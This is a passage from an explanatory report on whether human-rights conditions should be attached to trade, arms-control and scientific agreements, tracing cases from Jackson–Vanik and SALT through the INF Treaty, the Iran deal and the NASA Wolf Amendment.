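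Alton's first version would have taken the decision away from the executive, whereas most of the American laws described earlier let the executive judge compliance. The compromise guarantees time in Parliament but leaves the decision with ministers. Its threshold is also extremely high, because a government can imprison and torture its critics without committing genocide. In April 2021 the Commons passed a non-binding motion declaring that the Uyghurs were suffering genocide, but the government did not adopt that conclusion.

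### Do rights clauses reduce repression?

*Trading Human Rights* (2005), by the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton, is the best-known statistical case for rights clauses. She studied 177 states from 1972 to 2002 and divided their trade agreements into those with "hard" human rights standards, which tie the agreement's benefits to compliance, and those with "soft" standards, which only declare principles. She measured repression on a five-point scale covering killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and controlled for factors such as a country's earlier repression, wealth and political system.

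One study found that countries in trade agreements with hard human rights standards tended to become less repressive. It found no such consistent effect for soft standards or for human rights treaties without trade benefits. The proposed explanation was that hard standards change what a government stands to gain or lose, so it may reduce repression without becoming more sincere about human rights.

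The finding is somewhat surprising because many of the hard agreements in her study were the EU's, and the EU has rarely used its clauses. When it has, it has mostly cut aid. A threat can work without being carried out, but only if the governments concerned believe it.

Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt offered a different explanation in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited* (2013). A government that expects to keep torturing people has a reason not to sign an agreement with a human rights clause, while one that already plans to improve gives up little by signing. The members would then become less repressive even if the clause had no effect. Spilker and Böhmelt used statistical matching, which compares countries in such agreements with similar countries outside them, and found no reliable effect of hard standards on repression.

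Matching can pair countries only on characteristics that researchers have measured. These don't include a leader's private intention to reform, so matching reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it. The matching result still counts against Hafner-Burton's, because the apparent benefit should have remained under the closer comparison if the clauses had caused most of it.

However, selection may hide an effect that occurs before an agreement begins. Moonhawk Kim found in *Ex Ante Due Diligence* (2012) that countries seeking trade agreements with the United States improved their protection of labour rights before signing. A comparison that starts when an agreement takes effect would miss this improvement, or treat it as evidence that the country was already willing. Uzbekistan's progress on child labour between 2011 and 2016 also came before its agreement took effect.

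Evgeny Postnikov and Ida Bastiaens reported a more favourable result for the EU in *Does dialogue work?* (2014), finding that labour rights improved after EU agreements with labour provisions came into force. They credited dialogue and the involvement of local civil society. Both later studies concern labour rights, which a government may find easier to grant than an end to political repression. They support making demands before consent and following up afterwards, but they do not support the broader claim about torture and killings.

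All four studies examine how trade agreements affect people's rights. They do not consider what is lost when a rights clause prevents an agreement, such as the one Australia refused in 1997. Even a clear finding that clauses reduce repression would therefore not show that they are worth including in every negotiation.

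## Arms-control treaties and human-rights disputes

American legislators have attached human-rights conditions to trade far more readily than to arms control. Many senators who detested the Soviet government tried to stop treaties with it, but they argued mostly about missiles and cheating.

A rights objection is easy to confuse with doubts about verification. Someone with a rights objection would support the treaty if the other government freed its prisoners, while someone who doubts verification would support it if inspectors could count the weapons. Sakharov combined the two when he warned about a closed country that can hide what it is doing, because he treated repression as a reason to expect cheating.

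### SALT and the lost trade agreement

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969. President Nixon had first tried to link them to Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East, but he got little help and opened the talks anyway. Brezhnev also kept arms control separate from other disputes. In May 1972, two weeks after American forces mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, Brezhnev received Nixon in Moscow. There they signed the SALT I agreements, a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles.

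SALT I froze launchers at levels that left the Soviet Union with more than the United States, so Jackson had Congress urge that no later treaty set lower limits for the United States. Nixon signed that law on 30 September 1972, four days before Jackson introduced his emigration amendment. Jackson thus made emigration a condition for trade, while his condition for arms agreements was equal forces.

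The arms talks continued after Kissinger announced in January 1975 that the trade agreement would not take effect. Ford and Brezhnev had settled the outline of a second treaty at Vladivostok the previous November, and their negotiators met again in Geneva on 31 January, about two weeks after the announcement. The talks later stalled over American cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber. By early 1976 Ford also faced resistance from the Pentagon and a challenge for the Republican nomination from Ronald Reagan, who attacked détente.

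The dispute over emigration did not cause the deadlock over weapons. It had helped make détente unpopular, which may have indirectly hurt the arms talks, and Ford stopped using the word "détente" in March 1976. But the United States and the Soviet Union still signed a smaller treaty that May, on underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes.

### The Helsinki bargain

Thirty-five states, including the Soviet Union, the United States and nearly all of Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. The Soviet government had long wanted a conference where states would accept the borders drawn after the Second World War. In return, West European governments wanted commitments on human rights and contact between people. Kissinger showed little interest in those commitments at first, and no legislature required them.

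The Helsinki Final Act covered both security and human rights. Its ten principles included the inviolability of frontiers and respect for human rights. Governments promised to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, and to make it easier for divided families to reunite and for information to cross borders. The Act was not legally binding, so the Senate did not vote on it.

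Brezhnev could accept the human-rights provisions of the Helsinki Final Act more easily than Jackson–Vanik. He got his recognition of borders at once, every signatory made the same promises, and nobody had to certify Soviet compliance beforehand. Dobrynin recalled in his memoirs that some Politburo members feared foreign interference, and that Gromyko reassured them that they would remain masters in their own house. Soviet leaders apparently thought they were conceding little because they did not expect to change much.

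Critics who doubted that the Soviet Union would honour the human-rights commitments in the 1975 Helsinki Final Act were right for several years. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to report on Soviet breaches of the agreement. The authorities arrested him the following February and later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. By September 1982 so few members were still free that the group disbanded.

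The Helsinki Final Act gave activists a text that their own governments had signed and published. Czech and Slovak dissidents cited it in Charter 77, a declaration of January 1977. To monitor compliance, the US Congress set up a commission in 1976, which became a model for its later China commission. The Act also provided for regular follow-up meetings, where diplomats could ask about prisoners by name. Historians disagree about how much this contributed to the end of Communist rule, since economic failure and Gorbachev's refusal to use force in Eastern Europe also mattered.

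No government withdrew from the agreement over the arrests. Withdrawing would have meant giving up the main text that critics could use to judge Soviet conduct.

### Carter's letter to Sakharov

When Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, he wanted to criticise Soviet repression openly and negotiate deep cuts in nuclear weapons, and he said that neither should depend on the other. He wrote to Sakharov on 5 February, and on 1 March he received Vladimir Bukovsky, a dissident who had spent years in Soviet prisons and psychiatric hospitals. Brezhnev complained angrily to Carter about the correspondence with Sakharov.

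In late March, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance took new arms proposals to Moscow, and Soviet leaders rejected them within days. Many observers blamed Carter's support for dissidents, but the contents of the main proposal suggest a different explanation.

| Limit for each side, unless noted | Vladivostok, 1974 | American proposal, March 1977 | SALT II, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 | 1,800–2,000 | 2,400 at first, then 2,250 |
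| Those with multiple warheads | 1,320 | 1,100–1,200 | 1,320 |
| Soviet launchers for heavy missiles | 308, as under SALT I | 150 | 308 |

Brezhnev had persuaded his military to accept the Vladivostok limits. Carter asked him to reopen them and to give up half of his heaviest missiles, an important Soviet advantage. Vance also offered to sign a treaty on the Vladivostok limits and leave cruise missiles and the Backfire for later, but Soviet leaders wanted the treaty to limit cruise missiles.

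The quarrel over dissidents probably made Brezhnev less willing to consider Carter's surprising proposal fairly. But it does not explain the rejection well, because the talks recovered even though Carter kept criticising Soviet repression. In May, Vance and Gromyko agreed on a new framework in Geneva. The eventual treaty was much closer to the Vladivostok accord than to Carter's proposal.

The talks faced a harder test in July 1978, when a Soviet court tried Anatoly Shcharansky, a refusenik and a member of Orlov's group. The court convicted him of spying for the United States, a charge Carter had publicly denied, and sentenced him to thirteen years. During the trial Vance met Gromyko in Geneva to discuss SALT, although critics at home wanted him to stay away. Carter cancelled official scientific visits and blocked the sale of an American computer to Tass over the case, but he kept the arms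 talks going.

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. Over the previous two years, the Soviet authorities had imprisoned many of the people who monitored the Helsinki promises, but had also let far more Jews emigrate. Shcharansky was not freed until a prisoner exchange in February 1986. Carter's public support did not prevent the convictions, although it may have protected Sakharov for a time.

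### SALT II and Afghanistan

SALT II was already in trouble in the Senate before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it by only 9 votes to 6 in November 1979. Jackson and other opponents complained that the Soviet Union could keep 308 heavy missile launchers while the United States had none. They also doubted that American intelligence could detect cheating, because it had lost its listening posts in Iran after the revolution. News of a Soviet brigade in Cuba had delayed the treaty's supporters by several weeks.

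Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, to delay debate on the SALT II treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

SALT II was linked to Soviet conduct abroad. Freeing Shcharansky would not have revived the treaty, but withdrawing from Afghanistan might have. Even that is uncertain, because supporters probably already lacked the necessary 67 Senate votes before the invasion.

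The two governments kept many of the treaty's benefits without the Senate's consent. Each said it would respect the treaty as long as the other did, and they broadly observed its main limits until Reagan abandoned them in 1986, accusing the Soviet Union of violations. But the Soviet Union never had to remove the roughly 250 launchers and bombers it had above the treaty's final ceiling.

Carter's decision to shelve the SALT II treaty did not protect Soviet dissidents. On 22 January 1980, after Sakharov criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the authorities sent him into internal exile in the closed city of Gorky. By then Carter had also restricted grain sales and technology exports, so he had few penalties left to impose.

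### Reagan's four-part agenda

Reagan had opposed SALT II and distrusted détente, but during his first term his officials settled on a four-part agenda: arms control, human rights, regional conflicts such as Afghanistan, and direct relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Secretary of State George Shultz raised all four with his Soviet counterparts, pressing the human-rights demands separately but alongside the other three.

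Shultz argued publicly in October 1984 that strict linkage could let Soviet behaviour determine when the United States was free to pursue its own interests. Reagan had already applied this view in September 1983. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, he condemned the attack but kept his arms negotiators in Geneva.

Soviet negotiators ended those talks by leaving in November 1983 in response to the first deployments of new American missiles in Europe, according to *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, a summary by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Shultz and Gromyko agreed to resume the effort in January 1985.

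The four subjects did not always get equal attention. In the Congressional Record (1987), Byrd described a meeting between Shultz and the new Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that would cover all four but focus on finishing a missile treaty. When negotiators discuss human rights on a parallel track to arms control, they can easily leave human rights until last.

Reagan got some results by asking quietly. Seven Siberian Pentecostals had taken refuge in the American embassy in Moscow in 1978. In February 1983 Reagan raised their case privately with Dobrynin and indicated that he would not boast if the Soviet government let them go. They and their relatives left the country that summer, and Reagan kept his word. Jackson, by contrast, had publicized Kissinger's assurances in 1974. But the Pentecostals' release was a small concession, and we can infer little from it about whether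 quiet requests could have changed Soviet law.

The next obstacle to a missile treaty was a Soviet demand for linkage. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev would accept deep cuts only if Reagan also agreed to limit his planned missile defences. In February 1987 Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from exile, urged the Soviet government to drop that condition. Gorbachev did so two weeks later, for reasons that went well beyond Sakharov's advice, and the two governments could then negotiate separately on intermediate-range missiles.

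### Human-rights amendments to the INF treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* reports that these missiles carried only about 4 percent of the superpowers' warheads. Checks on compliance were much more ambitious than in earlier treaties. Inspectors could make up to twenty short-notice visits a year in the first years, and each government would station a team at a missile plant in the other country.

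Members of Congress were pressing the Soviet Union on human rights at the same time, often through separate measures. The Congressional Record's 1987 index entry *UNION OF SOVIET SOCIALIST REPUBLICS* lists a joint resolution on letting people with American spouses emigrate, which Congress handled the month the treaty was signed. The Record's *COMMITTEE ON FOREIGN RELATIONS (Senate)* shows that in March 1988 the committee considering the treaty also dealt with a resolution deploring the persecution of religious believers in Ukraine.

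Some people wanted to link arms control to human rights. Letters from David Saperstein, a rabbi who directed Reform Judaism's Washington office, discussed a human-rights amendment to the treaty. The *Congressional Record*'s index entry "SAPERSTEIN, DAVID" places them in the debates of 20 and 25 May 1988.

Senators could seek such an amendment in two ways. A change to the treaty's text would have bound both countries, so it required reopening the negotiations to get Soviet agreement. The Senate could also put conditions in its resolution of ratification, the document in which it gives consent. The Heritage Foundation's *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty* traces the practice of conditional consent to the Jay Treaty with Britain in 1794. If a condition only requires action by the President, the other government does not have to accept it.

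Larry Pressler, a Republican from South Dakota, proposed a requirement of that second sort, an amendment that would have made the President certify whether the Soviet Union was complying with the Helsinki Final Act. Reagan would have had to do this at the summit due to begin in Moscow on 29 May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves Major Arms Treaty in Time for Opening of Moscow Summit* (1988). The Senate defeated the amendment 86 to 10 on 27 May.

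If the word "whether" allowed Reagan to certify that the Soviet Union was breaking its promises and still bring the treaty into force, the amendment would have required a public judgement without making the treaty depend on it. Even so, it could have done harm, because Reagan would have had to say that Gorbachev was in compliance, which few senators would have believed, or accuse him of a breach while exchanging the ratification documents with him.

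Comparison with other votes helps separate human-rights objections from the others. The figures for the Symms and Helms proposals come from Voteview, a database of congressional votes, beginning with *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 566*. The table counts a vote to set a proposal aside as a vote against it.

| Proposal | Main concern | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symms: no treaty until the President certifies Soviet compliance with the 1972 missile-defence treaty | Past cheating | 11 | 85 |
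| Symms: the same for the 1963 nuclear test ban (Voteview) | Past cheating | 10 | 87 |
| Symms: the same for the bans on biological and chemical warfare (Voteview) | Past cheating | 11 | 86 |
| Symms: the same for SALT II (Voteview) | Past cheating | 8 | 89 |
| Helms: no exchange of documents until the President certifies Soviet reports on SS-20 missiles (Voteview) | Verification | 13 | 81 |
| Pressler: the President to certify whether the Soviet Union is complying with Helsinki | Human rights | 10 | 86 |
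| Wallop: any Soviet violation to be grounds for withdrawal | Future cheating | 30 | 66 |
| Wilson: no American obligation under an interpretation that does not bind the Soviet Union equally | Treaty interpretation | 45 | 53 |

Pressler's human-rights amendment got about as little support as the proposals on past cheating. Senators seem to have disliked any certification that could delay the treaty or reflect badly on it, whatever its subject. Pressler's amendment was probably milder than those of Steve Symms of Idaho, which would have postponed the treaty, yet it did no better. Malcolm Wallop's proposal, which would have let the treaty take effect and dealt with violations afterwards, got three times as many votes.

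The vote is a poor measure of how much senators cared about Soviet prisoners. Byrd had warned that Reagan would have no treaty for the summit if Republicans kept offering amendments, so a vote for Pressler's proposal risked delaying the treaty. Most senators also expected Reagan to raise human rights in Moscow without an order from them.

Pressler had more than one reason to doubt the treaty. He and Jesse Helms of North Carolina, its main opponent, cast the only two votes against it in committee, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Senate Panel Approves INF Treaty, 17-2*. But after his amendment failed, Pressler voted for the treaty. Only Helms, Symms, Wallop, Gordon Humphrey and Ernest Hollings opposed it in the final vote.

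The most serious dispute concerned the Senate's own power. Reagan's officials had reinterpreted the 1972 treaty on missile defences to permit more testing, and Democrats wanted to prevent him from reinterpreting the INF Treaty too. The Senate settled the dispute by voting 72 to 27 for a condition that Byrd proposed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*. The Senate's military and intelligence committees had also raised questions about inspections, which caused a delay because Shultz had to return to Geneva to clear them up.

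Senators did add a provision requiring the President to assert American concerns about human rights to the Soviet government. Reagan had little difficulty with this, since his briefing book for Moscow (Reagan Library, 1988) already covered prisoners of conscience, religious freedom and emigration alongside nuclear testing and chemical weapons. In a message of 10 June (Reagan Library), he objected to one provision of the Senate's resolution, the condition on treaty interpretation.

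On 30 May 1988 Reagan met dissidents and refuseniks at the American ambassador's residence in Moscow, which annoyed Soviet officials. Two days later he and Gorbachev exchanged the ratification documents for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and it took effect. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of building a missile that it banned.

### Rights and the talks on conventional forces

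Western governments tied arms negotiations to human rights at a Helsinki follow-up conference that opened in Vienna in November 1986. The Soviet Union wanted new negotiations on tanks, artillery and other conventional forces in Europe, as well as a human-rights conference in Moscow. Under the conference's rules, every government had to agree to the final document, and Western diplomats would not accept progress on security without progress on rights.

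The Reagan administration set its own conditions for the Moscow conference, including the release of political prisoners, more emigration and an end to the jamming of foreign radio stations. By the time Shultz agreed in January 1989, the Soviet authorities had freed hundreds of prisoners and stopped the jamming. The final document also contained more precise promises on freedom of movement and religion. The arms talks opened in March and led to a treaty in November 1990 that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft across Europe.

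Linkage therefore did not prevent an arms agreement in this case, and Soviet citizens gained something while the West waited. Gorbachev was an unusually favourable partner because he wanted to cut military spending and was already releasing prisoners for reasons of his own. As in the earlier bargaining example, he had little to lose by conceding and much to gain. Brezhnev would have found the same demands far harder to accept in 1977.

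### New START and Russian repression

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, and restored inspections that had stopped when an earlier treaty expired in December 2009. The Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26 on 22 December, after a debate mainly about missile defence, verification, shorter-range nuclear weapons and funding for American warheads.

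Senators raised Russian abuses. John McCain of Arizona spoke about Sergei Magnitsky's death and the prosecution of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an imprisoned oil magnate who had opposed Putin. As part of his argument, McCain suggested that if Russian officials ignored their legal duties to their own citizens, they might also ignore those they owed to the United States.

McCain voted against the treaty, but his main amendment concerned the preamble's language on missile defence. It lost by 37 to 59, and another amendment, on shorter-range nuclear weapons, lost by 32 to 60. Neither included a demand that Russia free anyone, and both attracted far more support than Pressler's had in 1988.

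Worries about cheating did lead to conditions. In its resolution, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee called monitoring Russian compliance a high priority and an inability to do so a threat to national security. The resolution also required reports on a long-term monitoring plan. Inspections could address worries about cheating, but not McCain's concern about the character of the Russian government.

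Benjamin Cardin of Maryland kept arms control and human rights separate. In September 2010 he introduced an early version of the Magnitsky Act, with McCain as a co-sponsor, and three months later he voted for New START. Because his human-rights measures were in their own bill, he could support the treaty without abandoning them.

The treaty faced a similar test in early 2021, when it was about to expire. In a call with Putin on 26 January, President Biden raised the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the two agreed to extend New START for five years. A Moscow court sent Navalny to prison on 2 February, and the extension took effect the next day. In March the United States put sanctions on Russian officials over his treatment. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. Navalny died in prison a year later, and the treaty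 expired in February 2026.

### Iran's nuclear deal and its prisons

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept closer inspection in exchange for relief from nuclear-related sanctions only. American sanctions on Iranian officials responsible for torture, censorship and the 2009 crackdown stayed in force, as did similar European ones.

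Obama did not submit the Iran nuclear deal as a treaty, so it did not need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A law passed in May 2015 gave Congress a chance to block it. In that law, Congress declared that sanctions over human rights should remain and required regular reports that covered Iran's treatment of its people, but it did not make the deal depend on better treatment. The Senate voted 45 to 54 against an amendment by John Barrasso of Wyoming that would have brought sanctions back if the President could not certify that Iran was not supporting terrorism against Americans. That condition concerned Iran's conduct outside its borders rather than its treatment of its own people.

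Most of the opposition to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran concerned its expiry dates, the time Iran could take before admitting inspectors to suspected sites, and the money Iran would receive. That September, a Senate motion to end debate on a resolution of disapproval got 58 votes, two short of the 60 needed.

The United States negotiated over Americans held in Iran alongside the nuclear deal but separately from it. In May 2015 the Senate voted 90 to 0 for a resolution calling for their release, but did not make the deal conditional on it. Iran released four of them in a prisoner exchange on 16 January 2016, the day the main sanctions relief began. At about the same time, the United States made a separate payment of $400 million to settle an old arms dispute, and critics called it a ransom.

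Iranians gained much less. Iran executed nearly a thousand people in 2015, its highest recorded total in more than two decades. The Obama administration kept its human-rights sanctions but appears to have added no names to them between the nuclear deal and the end of Obama's term, although the agreement did not prevent it from doing so. Officials who have just finished a difficult negotiation may hesitate to provoke their partner, and if they do, they will make little use of a parallel human-rights track.

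President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. He objected to its expiry dates and inspections, and to Iran's missiles and support for armed groups abroad. His administration then listed twelve demands for a new agreement, which did not include better treatment of Iranians by their government.

Repression did affect the later attempt to restore the deal. Talks had stalled by early September 2022, partly because Iran wanted an international investigation into traces of uranium closed. That month Mahsa Amini, a young woman whom the morality police had arrested over her headscarf, died in custody, and security forces killed hundreds of people in the protests that followed. American officials said the deal was no longer their focus. Iran was also supplying drones for Russia's war in Ukraine, so it is hard to say how much the killings contributed to this shift. No law required the Biden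 administration to stop pursuing the deal, but a president can also give up on an agreement because pursuing it would be too embarrassing.

### North Korea after 1994

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two nuclear power reactors. The agreement did not cover human rights. Congress did not vote on the agreement, but it controlled the money for the oil and later demanded certifications before releasing some of it. The certifications covered nuclear compliance and relations with South Korea but did not address prison camps.

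The Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium. The United States and its partners stopped oil shipments, and North Korea expelled inspectors and restarted its reactor. Congress did not pass the North Korean Human Rights Act until 2004, so the act cannot have caused the collapse.

The North Korean Human Rights Act of 2004 provided money for refugees, broadcasts and human-rights groups, and created a special envoy. It urged that human rights be a key element of future negotiations but did not forbid an agreement that left them out. North Korea denounced the law as proof of American hostility and stayed away from the next round of six-country talks on its weapons. It also had other complaints and may have been waiting for the American election in November. It returned to the talks in July 2005 and that September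 signed a statement of principles promising to give up its nuclear weapons.

In January 2008 the envoy, Jay Lefkowitz, said that the United States should consider linking human rights to security in its dealings with North Korea. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice publicly replied that he did not work on the nuclear talks and did not speak for the administration on them.

Japan went further than the United States. North Korean agents had kidnapped Japanese citizens in the 1970s and 1980s, and North Korea had let five of them return in 2002. When the six governments agreed in February 2007 to send fuel oil in exchange for steps towards disarmament, Japan refused to pay a share until there was progress on the remaining abductees. The demand concerned Japanese citizens more than North Korea's treatment of its own people, but it made aid conditional in the same way. The other governments sent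 oil without Japan, and North Korea disabled parts of its reactor complex. In August 2008 North Korea promised Japan a new investigation into the kidnappings, then postponed it after Japan's prime minister changed. The nuclear talks broke down that December because North Korea would not accept a written plan for verifying what it had declared.

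## Rights conditions on nuclear, space and scientific cooperation with China

After the Tiananmen killings of June 1989, Congress fought President George H. W. Bush over China's trade status but largely agreed with him on technical cooperation. Bush had already stopped the launch of American satellites on Chinese rockets and halted work on a nuclear agreement. Congress wrote these steps into law in February 1990 and added others. Bans like these cost exporters some business and stop engineers and scientists from working together, sometimes on safety.

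### Two ways to lift the Tiananmen suspensions

Section 902 of *Public Law 101-246* (1990) let the President lift a suspension by reporting to the U.S. Congress either that China had made progress on political reform throughout the country, including Tibet, or that lifting the suspension was in the national interest. The reforms had to include lifting martial law, ending executions and other reprisals for nonviolent political expression, releasing political prisoners, showing more respect for human rights, and letting information flow more freely.

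The law did not define the national interest. Unlike a Jackson–Vanik waiver, a report of this second kind did not have to mention human rights.

| Suspended | Needed to lift it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Police equipment | A report of political reform or of national interest | No general lifting |
| Arms | The same | No general lifting |
| Satellites for launch on Chinese rockets | The same | Waivers for particular projects until 1998 |
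| Civil nuclear cooperation | The same, plus certifications about the spread of nuclear weapons | Lifted in 1998 |

Presidents used national-interest waivers for satellites. Bush cited the national interest in *Message to the Congress on Trade With China* (1992), and Clinton did the same for the Chinasat project in *Message to the Congress on Satellite Exports to China* (1996). The last such waiver came in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

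The waivers stopped because of worries about missiles. Rockets that launch satellites have much in common with those that carry warheads, and a congressional investigation concluded in 1998 that China's acquisitions of American technology had harmed national security. In *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*, the U.S. Congress opposed, on military grounds, any blanket waiver of section 902 for satellites. Congress had imposed the suspension over the killing of protesters, but it became part of a policy on military technology, and freeing prisoners would probably not have ended it.

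Presidents could also use the national-interest exception for safety purposes. In October 2010 President Obama used it to permit temporary exports of C-130 cargo aircraft to China for cleaning up oil spills at sea. The 1990 restrictions applied because the aircraft counted as military goods, so he had to report to Congress before they could be exported.

### Why nuclear cooperation resumed in 1998

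Section 902 suspended nuclear cooperation that had hardly begun. The United States and China had signed an agreement on civil nuclear energy in July 1985, when American officials suspected China of helping Pakistan build a nuclear bomb. That December, Congress allowed the agreement to take effect but barred exports under it until the President certified, among other things, that China was not breaking American rules against spreading nuclear weapons. Neither Reagan nor Bush made that certification.

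In June 1989, after Tiananmen, Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts proposed requiring the President to certify that China had ended martial law and that human rights had "significantly improved", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. The enacted law allowed a finding of national interest instead.

The conditions on nuclear weapons were stricter. The President still had to make the certifications required in 1985 and also certify that China had given "clear and unequivocal assurances" that it would not help other countries get nuclear explosives. A finding of national interest could not replace any of these certifications.

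Clinton met all these requirements on 12 January 1998. The White House's *China Nuclear Certification* (1998) announced that China had satisfied the "nuclear nonproliferation requirements". For the human-rights requirement, Clinton's *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (1998) relied on the national interest. He gave three reasons, none of which was an improvement in human rights: building on China's progress in controlling nuclear exports, improving relations "based on respect for international norms", and letting American companies compete for Chinese contracts. The congressional review period ended on 18 March without a law blocking the agreement, so cooperation could begin.

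In July 1997, 62 House members urged Clinton not to certify, and in November the House voted 393 to 29 to lengthen the review from 30 days to 120, but the change did not become law. Much of the opposition concerned Pakistan and Iran, though the House attached the longer review to a bill called the Political Freedom in China Act.

The nuclear conditions did get results. Before Clinton certified, China issued rules controlling its nuclear exports and joined a committee of exporting countries. According to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Moves to Implement Sino-U.S. Nuclear Agreement* (1998), it also gave a written assurance that it would end nuclear cooperation with Iran. The Congressional Research Service later found no sign of such cooperation in public American intelligence reports for 1997 to 2011. But China kept building reactors in Pakistan, apparently against the rules of a suppliers'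 group it joined in 2004.

The President could waive the law's human-rights demand but not its weapons demand, and China met the weapons demand far more fully. The waiver explains only part of this difference. Giving up contracts in Iran was also a much smaller concession than freeing political opponents, and American officials had asked for it consistently for years. A human-rights condition without a waiver might only have kept the agreement suspended after 1998.

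### The Wolf Amendment

Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA. In April 2011 he put a clause into a spending law that barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using their money to work bilaterally with China. The clause also barred NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors. Congress has repeated the ban in its yearly spending laws ever since.

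In *Rep. Wolf*, a November speech, Wolf (2011) listed human-rights abuses, espionage and China's economic policies among his reasons for restricting NASA's cooperation with China. But the first version of the restriction had no human-rights test and no exception for approved activities. Congress soon allowed activities that NASA certified would not pass sensitive technology to China, and added the human-rights test later, apparently in 2013 or early 2014.

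According to the Secure World Foundation's *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment*, NASA must now certify that the activity poses no risk of transferring technology or information that matters to national or economic security, and that it involves no "knowing interactions" with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human-rights violations. The Space Review notes that NASA must send the certification to two congressional committees and the FBI at least thirty days before the activity, with the agenda, place and main participants. Later laws extended the ban to the National Space Council and required the FBI to review certifications, according to The Aerospace Corporation (2025).

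The human-rights test in the ban on NASA's bilateral work with China requires nothing of the Chinese government. NASA can pass it by making sure that a particular official does not attend, and China could free every political prisoner without ending the ban. In this respect the test resembles Magnitsky-style sanctions more than Jackson–Vanik. Because the test only limits exceptions to the ban, a meeting without approval is forbidden even if no participant has abused anyone.

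A commentary from CSIS, the Washington research institute, argues that the amendment does nothing to promote human rights and gives China an opening to challenge NASA's leadership in space. China is not known to have released a prisoner or changed a law because of it. Supporters can answer that keeping American scientists from working with abusive officials is worthwhile even if those officials never change. Today, though, supporters more often defend the amendment on security grounds. *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement*, a May 2026 statement from the House Select Committee on China, discussed research security and China's defence industry but not prisoners, and identified hundreds of NASA-backed publications that might have broken the ban.

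### What NASA could and could not do

There is no reliable public count of the certifications, because NASA sends them to Congress and the FBI, and few cases are known. Wikiwand's *Wolf Amendment*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, mentions one that allowed contact over China's Chang'e-4 lunar mission. NASA had hoped to use an American orbiter to watch the spacecraft land on the far side of the Moon in January 2019.

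The exception has allowed American scientists only limited access to China's lunar samples. In late 2023 NASA certified to Congress that researchers it funded could apply for rock and soil that Chang'e-5 had brought back. In April 2025 China agreed to lend samples to institutions in several countries, including Brown University and Stony Brook University in the United States. But the amendment would largely keep American scientists from studying the first samples from the far side of the Moon, which Chang'e-6 returned in June 2024, according to a report cited by Wikiwand.

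NASA and universities have sometimes applied the ban more widely than its wording requires. In 2013 NASA officials turned away Chinese citizens who wanted to attend a conference on planets outside the solar system at a NASA centre in California. Several Western astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf wrote to NASA that his amendment covered individual Chinese citizens only if they represented their government, and NASA let them apply again.

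A broader reading of the Wolf Amendment has lasted longer at universities. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026) reports that since February 2021 NASA's guidance has counted Chinese universities as "China", although the law does not directly support this. An American professor with a NASA grant may therefore be unable to use it for joint work with a colleague at a university in Beijing, even if no money changes hands. Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* tells staff that work involving additional countries is generally permitted, so the two might be able to cooperate if a scientist from France joined them.

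The ban is hardest to defend on space safety. Verdict, a trade publication, complains that it hinders coordination of space traffic, which requires each country to know where the other's spacecraft are. The ban has not stopped all such contact. In early 2021 NASA and China exchanged data on the orbits of their Mars spacecraft to reduce the risk of collision. In October 2025 Alvin Drew, a NASA official, said the agency had for years warned China when satellites might come too close, and that China's space agency had just sent its first warning to NASA and offered to move its own satellite.

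The obstacles to regular safety work may therefore matter more than the ban on any particular message. Engineers can send a short warning, but they need meetings to agree on common procedures, and requiring certification thirty days in advance discourages those meetings.

Congress may tighten the rules further. *H.R. 7273* (2026), a bill on NASA's programmes, has its own restriction on funding for certain Chinese space and scientific activities. The House science committee approved the bill in February 2026, and it was still pending in late July, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA Reauthorisation Act Advances as Lawmakers Warn US Cannot Lose Space Race*.

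### The science agreement renewed in 2024

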